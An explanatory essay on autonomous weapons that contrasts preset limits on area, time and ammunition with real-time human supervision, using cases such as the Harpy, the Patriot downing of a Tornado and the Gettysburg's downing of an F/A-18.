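# Limiting what an autonomous weapon can do if it fails, and how this differs from supervising it

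## What it means to limit a weapon's autonomy, and why this is not supervision

A cruise missile is a pilotless, single-use aircraft that carries a warhead. Planners give it a target location and a route before launch. It then steers itself there, typically by comparing the ground below with a stored map. The flight can take several hours. In *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a working paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, Scharre and Horowitz (2015) point out that the people who fired the missile may have no live picture of the target just before impact. With some models, they could not call the missile back even if they had such a picture.

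Nobody is watching such a missile, so the harm it can do is limited only by what people settled before launch. The missile goes to one place that they picked, has fuel for one trip, and explodes once. If its guidance fails, it may hit the wrong building, but it cannot go on to hit a second. These limits cap the harm, but the harm can still be large, and they don't correct a bad choice of target.

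The same idea applies to weapons with more freedom than a cruise missile. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without a person choosing each one. Its users can limit in advance what it may attack, where, for how long and how many times, which is called bounded autonomy. Or they can have a person watch the weapon as it acts, with the ability to stop it in time to make a difference, which is called real-time supervision. People often call both "human control", which obscures how much the two methods differ in what they need to work.

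### Three questions and four weapons

Arguments about autonomy in weapons tend to conflate three questions: who chose the target, whether anyone can intervene after launch, and how far the weapon can act by itself in area, time and number of targets.

The table applies these questions to four weapons: the cruise missile, an air-defence system that shoots down incoming missiles, a remotely piloted drone, and the Israeli Harpy. The Harpy, which targets radars, is a loitering munition, a single-use flying weapon that waits over an area, finds a target and crashes into it.

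| Weapon | Who chose the target? | Can anyone intervene after launch or switch-on? | How far can it act by itself? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cruise missile sent at a fixed target | People, before launch | Often not; newer Tomahawks have a link through which a crew can redirect them | One route to one place, for up to several hours, then one explosion |
| Air-defence system in automatic mode | Nobody picks each target; software fires at whatever fits criteria that people set | Yes, the crew can shut it down, though perhaps only after a wrong shot | Only around the ship or base it defends, but for as long as it stays on and has ammunition |
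| Anti-radar loitering munition (Harpy) | Nobody picks the particular radar; the munition dives at one that fits its criteria | No | A search over a wide area lasting hours, then one explosion |
| Remotely piloted drone | The operator, for each attack | Yes, while the link holds | It may do some of its own flying, but it attacks nothing without an order |

Scharre and Horowitz compare the Harpy with HARM, an American missile that also homes on radars. HARM has a range of about 90 kilometres and flies at over 1,200 kilometres an hour, so it stays in the air for roughly four and a half minutes. The Harpy has a range of 500 kilometres and a top speed of 185 kilometres an hour, so it can stay up for at least 2.7 hours. HARM has so little time to search that anyone who fires it without a particular radar in mind wastes it, but a person can launch a Harpy knowing only that radars of the right type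 may turn up. A tight limit on time and area can therefore force a person to choose the target, while a looser limit can leave that choice to the software, even if the software is no more sophisticated.

Air defence combines limits and supervision in a different way. Scharre and Horowitz counted at least 30 countries that had air defence systems of this kind in service or in development. Examples include the American Aegis on ships and Patriot on land. Missiles and rockets arrive too fast for anyone to approve each shot, so people set the criteria for firing, switch the system on and watch. They also sit close enough to disable the hardware by hand if the software stops responding.

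Writers on the subject usually compress all of this into three phrases about a "loop". With a human in the loop, the weapon waits for approval. With a human on the loop, it acts unless someone stops it. With a human out of the loop, it acts and nobody has a chance to stop it. (SIPRI's *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), from the Stockholm peace research institute, credits a typology of the human–weapon relationship to Human Rights Watch.)

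The phrases are useful but can mislead. Scharre and Horowitz list guided weapons such as the cruise missile under "in the loop" because a person chose the target, but the same missile is "out of the loop" if the phrase is applied to the hours after launch. The phrases also don't indicate how much harm a device could do. In Scharre and Horowitz's example, a landmine and a toaster both run on a simple switch with the human out of the loop, yet they are not equally dangerous.

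### Predicting and correcting

Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, divides control over any autonomous machine into two abilities. Operators must be able to predict what the machine will do where they use it, including the conditions under which it will fail, so that they use it only where it will behave as they want. They must also be able to correct it when it errs. For a household thermostat, prediction alone is enough. Nobody supervises it while the owners are out, and they learn whether it worked only when they come home. They accept this because they know what a thermostat does and how little it can do wrong.

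Supervision depends on the supervisor being able to correct a failure, which means noticing that something is wrong, working out what, and acting before the harm is done. Scharre gives the example of a self-driving car that still has a steering wheel and a brake. These add a real safeguard if the car is moving slowly and the driver is attentive, but Scharre calls them an illusion of control when a distracted driver is travelling at highway speed in dense traffic.

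Limits depend mainly on prediction. Whoever sends a weapon to search a stretch of coast for two hours is predicting how its seeker (the sensor and software that find and home on a target) will behave there and what else will be there, and can be wrong about either. Horowitz, in ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, describes a pilot who fires a radar-homing missile at what seems to be a legitimate target. Nobody controls the missile after that, and the radar may turn out to be on top of a school or a hospital.

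Some limits require much less foresight, though. Nobody needs to understand how a seeker classifies fishing boats to know that a weapon with one warhead will attack once, or that it will come down when it runs out of fuel. Scharre's definitions allow for such limits, because he measures the consequence of a failure up to the point where a person corrects the system or it stops operating. The harm a weapon could do in that interval is its damage potential. Supervision tries to make the correction happen sooner, while a limit on fuel, time or ammunition makes the weapon stop sooner by itself, whether or not anyone has noticed the fault.

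A weapon can be limited, supervised, both, or neither. The air-defence system is both, because it has narrow criteria and a fixed post, and its crew can shut it down. A cruise missile without a return link has only its limits. A remotely piloted drone can roam and attack again, so its operator is the main restraint on it. The reusable radar-hunting drone that Scharre imagines could have neither protection. It would pick its own targets with no one able to intervene, and if it carried many missiles over a wide area, little would restrain it except its supply of fuel and missiles.

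Jamming can move a weapon from one of these conditions to another in mid-flight. According to Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026), AI-guided drones in Ukraine are increasingly able to choose their own targets when Russian jamming cuts off direct control. No one can then supervise the drone, and the only remaining protection is any limits set beforehand.

A single mechanism can also combine limits with supervision. In an interview with the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Scharre recommends "human circuit breakers", by analogy with the automatic halts that stop stock trading when prices swing too hard. The weapon would act on its own up to a bound, and a person would then have to act before it could continue. This helps when the supervisor is distracted or out of contact, because the attack stops at the bound instead of continuing as it would under ordinary on-the-loop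 supervision.

### Brittleness and unintended engagements

It is hard to predict from trials how a weapon will perform elsewhere, because automated systems are often brittle. They can equal or beat people under expected conditions and then fail abruptly outside them. Scharre traces this brittleness to the same literalness that makes machines reliable: they do what they are programmed to do and cannot judge whether it still makes sense.

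In his example from military aviation, eight American F-22 fighters on their first deployment to the Pacific suffered a total computer failure as they crossed the international date line, and the air force came close to losing them. Everyone knew where the date line was, but the testers had not found out how the software would react to it.

Software that learns from examples, instead of following written rules, can fail in ways that are even harder to anticipate. Scharre cites an experiment on image classifiers that generally identified objects about as well as people do. When shown patterns that look to a human like static or wavy lines, the classifiers identified animals or other objects with more than 99.6 percent confidence, whereas a person who guesses poorly in fog usually knows they are guessing. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report from the American AI policy group ARI, says that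 a targeting algorithm can be confidently wrong outside the conditions of its training, and that operators cannot count on catching the error in real time. Brittleness is therefore a problem for supervisors as well as for people who set limits.

Scharre told 80,000 Hours that brittleness is not inherently a problem if users know where the system works and where it does not. But people see a machine do one task well and assume it can do a related task too. Early users of self-driving features saw their cars stay in a lane and assumed the cars could drive safely, and some of those cars then hit concrete barriers and parked fire trucks.

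Limits can keep a weapon within the conditions its users understand, and older weapons got much of their predictability this way. Fleming (2025) writes in *Why we should limit the autonomy of AI-enabled weapons* that early self-targeting weapons had narrowly defined uses and responded to signals such as the radio emissions of specific targets. But limits work only if somebody knows where the safe conditions end. According to Scharre, a complex system may behave predictably nearly all the time, yet nobody can verify its behaviour under every condition it might meet. In war, an enemy will look for the conditions that the testers missed.

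Limits and supervision both guard against unintended engagements, meaning attacks on something the operators did not mean to attack, or attacks that do more harm to bystanders than the operators accepted. Scharre takes the term from US military policy and lists the possible results as deaths on one's own side, civilian casualties and escalation in a crisis.

A weapon can carry out an unintended attack without malfunctioning. Automatic guns on warships fire at objects whose speed and angle of approach fit a set profile, and Schraagen observes in *Bounded Autonomy* that they will also destroy a friendly target that fits it. A missile that strikes a real enemy radar on a hospital roof has also worked as designed. In both cases, people failed to foresee what their targeting criteria would include. Scharre grants that people who approve each attack also make terrible mistakes, but he argues for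 keeping them because someone who must approve the next attack has a chance to notice that the last one went wrong.

### The phrase "bounded autonomy"

Schraagen's closing chapter in a book on the military use of AI gives "bounded autonomy" its fullest treatment in this field, by analogy with Herbert Simon's idea of bounded rationality. In the 1950s Simon argued that the human mind is very small compared with the problems it has to solve, so people build a simplified model of their situation and act sensibly within it.

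Schraagen applies the argument to machines, starting from a demanding account of autonomy by another researcher, Kaber. In that account, a fully autonomous agent has viability (it can keep functioning in its surroundings), independence (it needs no help from others) and self-governance (it sets its own goals). No current weapon meets that standard, but each has a weaker form of all three properties. Current weapons function for a while in certain conditions, depend on parameters that people set during targeting, and pursue goals that come from the mission. Schraagen therefore concludes that all autonomous weapons today are only boundedly autonomous.

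Schraagen then separates "platform autonomy", a weapon's capacity to select and attack targets once active, from "mission autonomy", which covers what the weapon should do and within which constraints. The second term is confusing because it describes autonomy held by people, often hundreds of them. He wants debate to focus more on these constraints and less on what happens after activation. He even suggests that a Tomahawk cruise missile that no operator directly controls could fit international humanitarian law (IHL, the law that governs the conduct of war) better than a weapon whose operator must decide under extreme time pressure, because the missile's planners had time to think.

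This use of "bounded" has two problems. First, the word changes meaning. In the analogy with Simon, it means that the machine cannot cope with the variety of the real world, but in the discussion of missions, it means that people have restricted the machine on purpose. A long-range drone with a poor seeker has very limited ability, yet there is little limit on what it might destroy. Second, if every weapon in service counts as boundedly autonomous, the term cannot help anyone tell a well-confined weapon from a badly confined one. The narrower sense is more useful for that purpose: autonomous action that people have confined in advance by limits on targets, area, time and number of attacks.

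The other difficulty is an objection from Eggert, a fellow contributor to the book, that human control before activation hardly shows that control is unnecessary afterwards. Schraagen accepts this, but replies that a wish to control a Harpy in flight must come from distrust of its criteria or its testing, and that tests should have revealed any gap between what people ordered and what the weapon does. This reply depends heavily on the tests, and elsewhere in the chapter Schraagen warns that trial conditions often fail to represent the conditions of use, and that surprise is always present. If so, his reply does not answer Eggert's objection for any weapon that meets conditions its testers did not try.

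Other writers use related terms, and no usage has become standard. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) uses "limited or 'last mile' autonomy" for systems that make the final selection of a target within parameters and constraints that designers or operators set in advance, and that do not search vast unbounded areas. Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) use "limits" in the title of *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* and "human control" in its subtitle.

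### Is a cruise missile autonomous?

People also disagree about whether a missile that guides itself after launch is autonomous. Scharre and Horowitz would call it semi-autonomous if it attacks only targets a person has selected. Some critics answer that a missile with its own seeker selects a target when the seeker locks on. Scharre and Horowitz reply that, by that standard, autonomous weapons have existed since the Second World War and the whole debate is pointless. Schraagen partly accepts that conclusion. He argues that loitering munitions and missiles do not differ in kind, because people program the target parameters of both.

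Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, describes a continuing lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapon" means, and *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) reports that no universally accepted benchmark exists for deciding whether a weapon is fully autonomous. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) proposes a definition based on whether the weapon can identify, select and engage targets "without contemporaneous human input". The word "contemporaneous" matters because limits set in advance are also human input.

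Official definitions help decide which reviews a weapon must pass, but the label matters less for safety. Whether or not the cruise missile is called autonomous, people picked its destination, it will fly for the same number of hours, perhaps with nobody able to recall it, and it will explode once. Those facts affect how much harm it can do if something goes wrong.

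## Estimating the harm a failure could do

To decide how tightly to limit a weapon, people need to estimate how much harm it could do if it failed. Scharre divides this risk into the probability that the weapon will act against its operators' intentions and the consequence if it does. Multiplying the two gives the harm to expect on average. It helps to estimate them separately because the probability is hard to measure for a weapon that rarely fails, while the worst consequence depends largely on things that can be counted, such as missiles and hours of fuel.

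It also makes sense to plan as if the failure will happen. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents are inevitable, given enough time, in systems that are both complex and "tightly coupled", meaning that trouble in one part passes straight to the next. *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), predicts that at least some autonomous weapons will fit that description. If that's right, better engineering makes failures rarer but doesn't eliminate them, so someone still has to estimate the harm the remaining ones could do.

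### From a list of factors to a number

Scharre's estimate of damage potential starts with the "inherent hazard" of the task, which depends on what the weapon does and where. A weapon that drops 2,000-pound bombs is more hazardous than one that fires a taser, and a weapon that targets people endangers civilians more than one that targets only tanks or radars. Damage potential also grows with how long a failure lasts before it is corrected, how fast the weapon can attack, how much ammunition it carries and how far it can travel. An intercontinental bomber with 40,000 pounds of bombs has far more damage potential than a small drone with a pistol, even if both are fully autonomous.

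Scharre lists these factors but doesn't combine them into a formula. Simply multiplying them all would give absurd answers, since a gun with ten rounds cannot fire an eleventh however long it takes someone to switch it off. Ammunition sets one ceiling on the number of wrong attacks, and time sets another. The lower one applies:

wrong attacks by one weapon ≤ the smaller of *M* and *r* × *T*

Here *M* is the number of attacks the weapon has ammunition for, *r* is the number it can make per hour, and *T* is the number of hours until a person stops it or it stops by itself. The product *r* × *T* is rounded up to a whole number because the first wrong attack may come at once. For several identical weapons with the same fault, the number of attacks is multiplied by *N*, the number of weapons active at the time. The total harm is the number of attacks multiplied by the harm one wrong attack does,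 which depends on the inherent hazard.

Reach is not a separate variable because it affects the estimate by determining what the weapon can find. A drone with eight missiles can't make eight mistakes in an area that holds only three things it could mistake for a target, so the choice of search area can further reduce the number of possible mistakes.

Suppose a drone carries eight missiles and can attack once every ten minutes, so it takes 80 minutes to use them all. A supervisor who takes half an hour to notice a fault and stop the drone limits it to three wrong attacks, but one who takes two hours prevents none, because the drone has already fired all its missiles. If the drone can attack once a minute, the supervisor who takes half an hour also prevents none. Sending the drone out with only two missiles limits the wrong attacks to two in all these cases.

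The lower of *M* and *r* × *T* limits the harm. Faster supervision therefore helps only once *r* × *T* falls below *M*, and a smaller load helps only while *M* is the lower of the two.

According to *Stop Saying "AI"*, early autonomous weapons were comparatively simple and constrained, and AI makes longer and more open-ended deployments possible. Longer deployments raise *T* for any weapon that nobody is watching, and they usually extend its reach. The ammunition on board may then be the only remaining limit on the harm it can do.

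This estimate is an upper bound on the harm rather than a forecast. The actual harm could be lower, because a drone with a broken seeker might find nothing to attack, or might crash. The bound is useful because it can be calculated without guessing how the seeker will break.

### Four radar hunters with the same seeker

Scharre's demonstration uses four weapons that attack radars. Two are real, the HARM missile and the Harpy loitering munition, and two are imaginary drones that can return to base. Only one of the drones waits for a person's approval before each shot. All four weapons could use the same seeker and targeting software, so they could all have the same fault, in which the seeker misidentifies friendly or civilian objects as enemy radars.

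A HARM missile can hit the wrong object only if that object is within the seeker's view during the missile's few minutes of flight. A person decides on every launch, so the crew can stop firing after a bad result.

A Harpy with the same fault searches for over two and a half hours across a much wider area, so it is more likely to come across something it will misidentify. Scharre counts this as higher damage potential, but it is a higher chance of one wrong attack, since each Harpy, like each HARM, explodes only once. The bigger difference is that the operators may be unable to recall the Harpies already in the air when they learn of the fault.

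A person picks HARM's target, so they can consider whether the radar is in a city. Someone launching a Harpy can only judge whether attacking radars somewhere in the area is acceptable in general.

The drone that waits for approval can search as widely as a Harpy. When it finds a radar, it sends the target's details to a controller, perhaps with a picture of the surroundings. If the controller approves, it fires a HARM-like missile. One missile might still go astray, but the controller can refuse the next shot.

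The drone that doesn't wait can go on attacking the wrong things until it has no missiles left. Scharre imagines such a drone staying in the air for 8 to 24 hours and possibly flying thousands of miles.

The numbers in this table are invented, apart from the one warhead on each missile and munition.

| Weapon | How a military uses it | Most wrong attacks before anyone can step in |
| --- | --- | --- |
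| HARM | Fires one at a time and checks each result | 1 or 2 |
| Harpy | Has 20 in the air | 20 |
| Drone that waits for approval | Has 20 in the air with 8 missiles each | 1 or 2 if controllers halt everything after the first error; 20 if each approves one shot at the same moment |
| Drone that does not wait | Has 20 in the air with 8 missiles each | 160 |

The first row depends at least as much on how the crew behaves as on the missile. A squadron that fires 20 HARMs in one salvo can make 20 errors, the same as with 20 Harpies. Pausing to check the result keeps the number to one or two, and a short flight makes that pause practical. A crew that fires a HARM every ten minutes can learn what happened to the first before it launches the second. At the same pace, a crew could launch about fifteen more Harpies while the first was still searching.

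The crew also has to find out what the missile hit. Scharre concedes that a person in the loop may not learn of a fault until after the harm is done. If nobody reports that the missile landed on a clinic, the crew has no reason to stop, and there could be ten errors instead of the one or two in the table.

### When identical weapons fail together

Twenty drones can make 160 wrong attacks only if all of them go wrong in the same operation. This would practically never happen if their faults were independent, but the drones run the same software, and Scharre points out that a flaw in one is likely to be present in all the others. An enemy who finds a way to hack one can probably hack the rest. A single fault that makes many identical weapons go wrong in the same way at the same time is called a common failure.

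Suppose, for illustration, that each of the 20 drones has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in an operation, and that a failed drone attacks eight wrong targets.

If the failures are independent, at least one drone fails in about one operation in 50. In nearly all of those operations, only one drone fails, and it makes eight wrong attacks. Two or more drones fail in about one operation in 5,300.

If instead the failures all come from one shared flaw, 999 operations in 1,000 have no failures and the remaining one produces 160 wrong attacks.

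Both cases average 0.16 wrong attacks per operation. Neither this average nor the reliability of a single drone shows how they differ.

Real fleets fall somewhere in between. A shared flaw usually needs a trigger, and weapons in different places may not all encounter it. Eight F-22s encountered theirs at the same time because they were flying together when they crossed the International Date Line and their computers shut down. A trigger that comes through a shared network can reach every weapon at once, even if the weapons are far apart.

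In August 2025, a global outage of the Starlink satellite network left two dozen of the US Navy's unmanned boats drifting off California and halted operations for almost an hour, according to *Starlink Outage Exposes Pentagon's Growing Reliance on SpaceX* (2026), a Reuters story published by Marine Link. During tests that April, the navy had already found that Starlink had trouble keeping a solid connection when crews ran many vehicles at once. A test with one boat would have missed that problem, because the number of boats was part of the cause.

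Software has stopped a fleet of boats too. Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* excerpts a *Wall Street Journal* investigation by Shelby Holliday and colleagues into a May 2025 navy exercise with 30 drone boats that relied on Lattice, Anduril's autonomy software. The boats rejected their inputs and went idle. They became a potential hazard to other vessels, and crews towed them in through the night until nine the next morning. The navy said it had handled the exercise safely. In a follow-up report, four sailors warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless someone corrected and checked the software configuration immediately.

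Both incidents are evidence that dozens of unmanned machines can fail together. Neither involved a wrong attack, so they provide little evidence of how often armed machines would fail by attacking. The damage stayed small in both cases because the boats stopped. If they had carried weapons and their software had kept searching for targets, the same faults could have done much more harm.

A backup helps only if whatever disables the main system doesn't also disable the backup. Scharre cites the Fukushima nuclear plant, which had 13 emergency generators. The 2011 tsunami came over the flood walls and knocked out 12 of them because they stood together on low ground. A second seeker that runs the same recognition software as the first has a similar weakness. UNIDIR adds that backups can also cause accidents, because they make a system harder to understand and encourage its operators to take more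 risks.

A shared failure can also disable the stop button. People who supervise weapons from a distance depend on software and a radio link to halt them, and Scharre warns that a single hack could both start the wrong attacks and lock the operators out. The time to correction, *T*, would then rise from the few minutes a supervisor needs to however long the fuel lasts. It is therefore risky to assume that a fault won't change *T*. A careful estimate would calculate the harm twice, once with the stop button working and once without it.

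### People can fail together too

Scharre argues that human variety protects armies against failures on this scale, because different people in the same situation often come to different conclusions. One person's mistake can kill many people, but he thinks it extremely unlikely that thousands of soldiers across a battlefield would all make exactly the same mistake.

This is plausible when each soldier looks at the world and judges it separately, but soldiers often follow the same orders, rely on the same intelligence reports and see the same processed data on their screens.

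Scharre's own examples include some errors of this kind. In 1979 someone left a training tape in a computer at NORAD, the North American air defence command, and officers there at first believed a Soviet attack had begun. The following year a faulty computer chip caused another false alarm. It reached the president's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, who heard that 2,200 Soviet missiles were on their way and was about to tell President Carter when NORAD realised the mistake. In each case, the variety of the people involved helped little while the display gave them all the same false picture.

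Training can also lead different crews to make the same mistake. On 24 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado and killed its crew. The software had mistaken the aircraft for a radar-homing missile, and the operator accepted this and approved the shot. An army investigation partly blamed the culture of the whole Patriot community, which it criticised for "trusting the system without question". If every crew has that habit, a different battery could easily shoot down a second Tornado for the same reason.

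*AI and Autonomy in War* (Lewis, 2018), a report from the American research organisation CNA, gives examples that involve no autonomous weapons. In Pakistan, the United States carried out "signature strikes", in which people decided to kill based on signs that a group was probably militant, without knowing who the individuals were. These strikes killed noncombatants, including several hostages. In Afghanistan, analysts reviewed several hundred incidents to find out what was causing civilian casualties. Commanders then used the findings to correct a shortcoming that had persisted through four earlier versions of their guidance to the troops.

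Scharre's claim is too strong, because people do make the same mistake in large numbers when it comes from a source they share. They usually make it more slowly than software would, and somebody may catch it. The 1979 alarm ended because early-warning radars, which did not depend on the tape, showed no attack. Scharre also notes that the Patriot operators quickly regained control once the system was clearly malfunctioning, and argues that a Patriot nobody could halt might have shot down many more friendly aircraft. The Afghan case is less comforting, because a slow error that goes unnoticed through four sets of orders can also kill many people.

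Protection against mass failure therefore depends on independent information, which additional people provide only if they have it. This changes the third row of the table, where the figure of one or two assumes that somebody has a reason to doubt the machine. If the controllers of the 20 drones see only the label and picture that each drone sends, and have learned to trust the label, they could approve all 160 shots. Requiring approval would still be safer than not requiring it, because each shot would need its own approval and any controller might refuse.

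### Harm that the count leaves out

A weapon can cause serious trouble without making a wrong attack. The day after the Tornado was shot down, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot fired at the battery and destroyed its radar, but killed nobody. The Patriot had not fired, so the formula would give zero wrong attacks.

Scharre credits John Borrie, a UNIDIR researcher, with suggesting that an armed machine that has stopped responding to commands can cause problems even if it never attacks. Nobody wants to go near it, just as nobody wants to go near a mad guard dog, and its owners may have to keep their own forces out of the area.

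A more serious gap concerns attacks that start or widen a war. A Harpy doesn't come back, so it can't be sent on patrol, and launching one already amounts to a decision to use force. A reusable drone can patrol a tense border before any fighting has begun. Scharre argues that if such a drone is fully autonomous and its weapons are live, its operators may have handed over the decision to start hostilities along with the choice of target.

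Suppose the drone detects an enemy air-defence radar and destroys it. The seeker has worked perfectly, and the drone's owners would want to hit this target in wartime, but they did not want to hit it that day. This one wrong attack may start a war, and cutting the drone's load from eight missiles to one would not prevent that.

Scharre told 80,000 Hours that a commander can tell soldiers to defend themselves but not to start a war, and trust them to work out what that means as events unfold. He was less sure that AI systems would understand the consequences of their actions in the same way, and thought that adding a lot of autonomy to a crisis like the Cuban Missile Crisis would make it more brittle. Colijn and Podar (2025) also warn in *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* that even rigorously tested autonomous weapons may behave harmfully in real conditions and could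 escalate a conflict.

The best-known case of a person stopping such a chain involved a warning system rather than a weapon. In September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system indicated that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, thought a first strike would involve far more than five, and he didn't much trust the new system, so he reported a malfunction. The satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off clouds. Nobody knows what Soviet leaders would have done if he had reported an attack, but the harm that one false alarm could have caused did not depend on how many false alarms there were.

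The harm also depends partly on how the other side responds, and it may have autonomous weapons too. Scharre compares this to the stock market crash of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index lost nearly 10 percent of its value within minutes. The first official report blamed an automated program that sold in 20 minutes what would normally have taken several hours to sell, and high-speed trading programs that reacted to it. Other investigators have disputed that account, and American prosecutors later charged a trader in London with manipulating the market, but most analyses agree that the programs made the crash worse. Scharre worries about a "flash war" in which autonomous weapons on both sides set each other off in the same way. Stock exchanges can halt trading automatically during a crash, but there is no neutral party with the power to halt a war.

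No such war has happened, and the market is only an analogy. Missiles and aircraft take time to cross a distance, so the physical part of an exchange would unfold over minutes or hours, not milliseconds. The harm done by one wrong attack depends on when it happens. A missile that might destroy one radar in the third month of a war might start the war if it flew a week before the fighting. Limiting when and where the weapon is live addresses this risk directly, while limiting the number of attacks does little to reduce it.

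### Averages and worst cases

The discussion so far has covered how bad a failure could be. A defender of autonomous weapons can fairly reply that people often make mistaken attacks, and that a more accurate machine would make fewer.

Soldiers in Afghanistan, Iraq, Syria and Yemen killed civilians by mistake, often because they took them for combatants. Lewis thinks AI could reduce such misidentifications. It could also watch a target area and warn when the danger to bystanders has risen above an earlier estimate. Drawing on the philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, Lewis argues that a machine should put civilians at no greater risk than a human soldier would. Simpson and Müller note that society accepts some risk from medicines and bridges, but they object to shifting risk from soldiers on to civilians. If a machine clearly does better than a soldier, Lewis adds, states might even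 be legally obliged to use it, because the law of war requires them to take feasible precautions.

Lewis wants militaries to settle the question by using operational data to compare how often each type of weapon harms civilians. Analysts made a comparison of this kind for Afghanistan and found that drones were more likely than manned aircraft to cause civilian casualties, which people had not realised before.

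Scharre accepts that an autonomous weapon could be less likely to fail than a human-controlled one and still be too dangerous, because a whole fleet might fail together. Lewis's test compares average harm over many uses, whereas Scharre worries mainly about the worst single event.

An autonomous weapon can hit fewer wrong targets than a human-approved one in normal use and still risk a much larger failure. For example, a military might make 10,000 attacks a year. If people approve each attack and 1 in 50 hits the wrong target, that makes 200 wrong attacks. If autonomous drones reduce the rate to 1 in 200, the number falls to 50. But the drones might also have a 1 in 10 chance each year of a shared failure in which every active drone fires all eight of its missiles at the wrong targets.

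With 20 drones active, that failure means 160 wrong attacks. Spread over the years, they raise the annual average by 16, to 66, which is about a third of the human figure. By Lewis's test, the drones do much better than people. With 200 drones active, the failure means 1,600 wrong attacks and raises the average by 160, to 210, which makes the drones slightly worse than the people they replaced.

Accuracy did not change between the two cases. Only the size of the fleet did. Note also that the common failure stays away in nine years out of ten, and in each of those years the operational data would show 50 wrong attacks against 200. A military that relied on its records would have every reason to expand the fleet, and the expansion would be what made the rare failure so costly. (The human side of the sum deserves an allowance for shared failures too, given the Afghan guidance, and this would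 help the drones.)

The kind of data Lewis wants is enough to answer the question about averages, provided someone adds a realistic allowance for failures that haven't happened yet. The two sides mainly disagree about that allowance, and nobody has good figures for it.

Whether the average or the worst case matters more depends on the use. The average matters a great deal to people who live under years of air strikes, and it would be wrong to dismiss a weapon that cut civilian deaths by three quarters because of a remote chance of something worse. A government that sends armed drones to patrol near a nuclear-armed rival has to care more about the worst case, because one failure could lead to a war it doesn't survive. In air defence, going without autonomy also has a bad worst case, because a large salvo could overwhelm the crew.

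A military can often improve both figures, because it can limit the number of attacks without making the seeker less accurate. Suppose a human circuit breaker stops each of the 20 drones after it fires two of its eight missiles, until someone approves more. The worst case falls from 160 wrong attacks to 40. But the limit can also make the drones less effective. If the enemy jams the link just as a dozen real radars switch on, each drone will have six missiles that it isn't allowed to use.

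## What supervision in real time can and cannot do

To work, real-time supervision requires a link to the weapon, a display that shows the failure, a person who notices and understands it, a stop command that takes effect, and enough time for all of this to happen.

On 17 April 1999, during NATO's air war over Kosovo, the crew of an American F-15E had everything they needed to stop a mistaken attack. They were trying to hit a Serbian early-warning radar with a weapon that the weapons officer steered by remote control, using an infra-red picture from its nose. Scharre relates that the picture became clearer twelve seconds before impact and showed what looked like a church steeple. Nine seconds later, the officer steered the weapon into an empty field. The tape of the flight showed the outline of an Orthodox church and no identifiable radar.

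A preset limit would not have saved the church because planners had already confined the weapon to a single location, apparently the wrong one.

Supervision is fragile because it needs all five of these things at once. If each were present nine times out of ten, independently of the others, all five would be present only about 59 percent of the time. In combat they are not independent, because a heavy missile attack leaves less time, crowds the display and tires the crew, and the enemy may also be jamming the link.

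### How supervision breaks down

If the link fails, the weapon follows the instructions programmed for that case. Those instructions are a limit set in advance, and they have to be good enough without a supervisor.

A supervisor's display can be wrong without showing any sign of a fault. Most supervisors of air defences never see the target, only a symbol that software has assigned to a radar track. In December 2024 the US Navy cruiser Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 that was returning to its aircraft carrier in the Red Sea. According to The Washington Times (2025), the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft had malfunctioned, so the returning jets appeared on screen as unknown contacts, and the new shift in the ship's combat centre did not know about the malfunction. Other data should have shown them that the jets were friendly. Both airmen ejected just before the missile struck.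 The cruiser also fired at a second jet, which narrowly escaped.

Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that commanders saw the disaster coming too late to make the radio call that warns of friendly fire. The navy's findings, summarised in The War Zone's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*, include too little joint training and a lack of "forceful backup", the navy's term for crew members speaking up when they think a colleague is making a mistake. The published findings concern people's decisions, so they are poor evidence about automatic fire. But a supervisor watching an automatic weapon on the same screens would have had the same false picture.

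A supervisor who notices that something is wrong may still not understand it. In 1970 the astronauts on Apollo 13 heard a bang and felt their spacecraft jolt, but Scharre writes that they and mission control took 17 minutes to trace the strange instrument readings to their source. A person watching a weapon from hundreds of kilometres away has less to go on, because they can't feel a jolt like that.

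### The Tornado

The most thoroughly investigated failures of supervision involve the US Army's Patriot air-defence system, which fires only when an operator approves in semi-automatic mode but fires unless an operator stops it in automatic mode. The army sent Patriot to the 2003 invasion of Iraq to shoot down ballistic missiles. Crews could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars.

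The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) describes how a Patriot battery shot down the British Tornado. The aircraft was returning to its base in Kuwait at 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March (Scharre gives the date as 24 March). As the aircraft began its descent, the Patriot crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. Their equipment sent the track an electronic query that friendly aircraft are supposed to answer automatically, but received no answer. The crew had about a minute to decide. They fired, and the missile killed the pilot and navigator instantly.

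The British board of inquiry found many contributing causes. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, probably a power failure, that the airmen did not know about. The battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler identification signal that all coalition aircraft were using. Its communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so it had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider airspace. The army had also trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The board concluded that if this crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

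US Central Command put more weight on the aircraft's transponder. Its investigators found that the crew had followed the rules of engagement and had not been negligent, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

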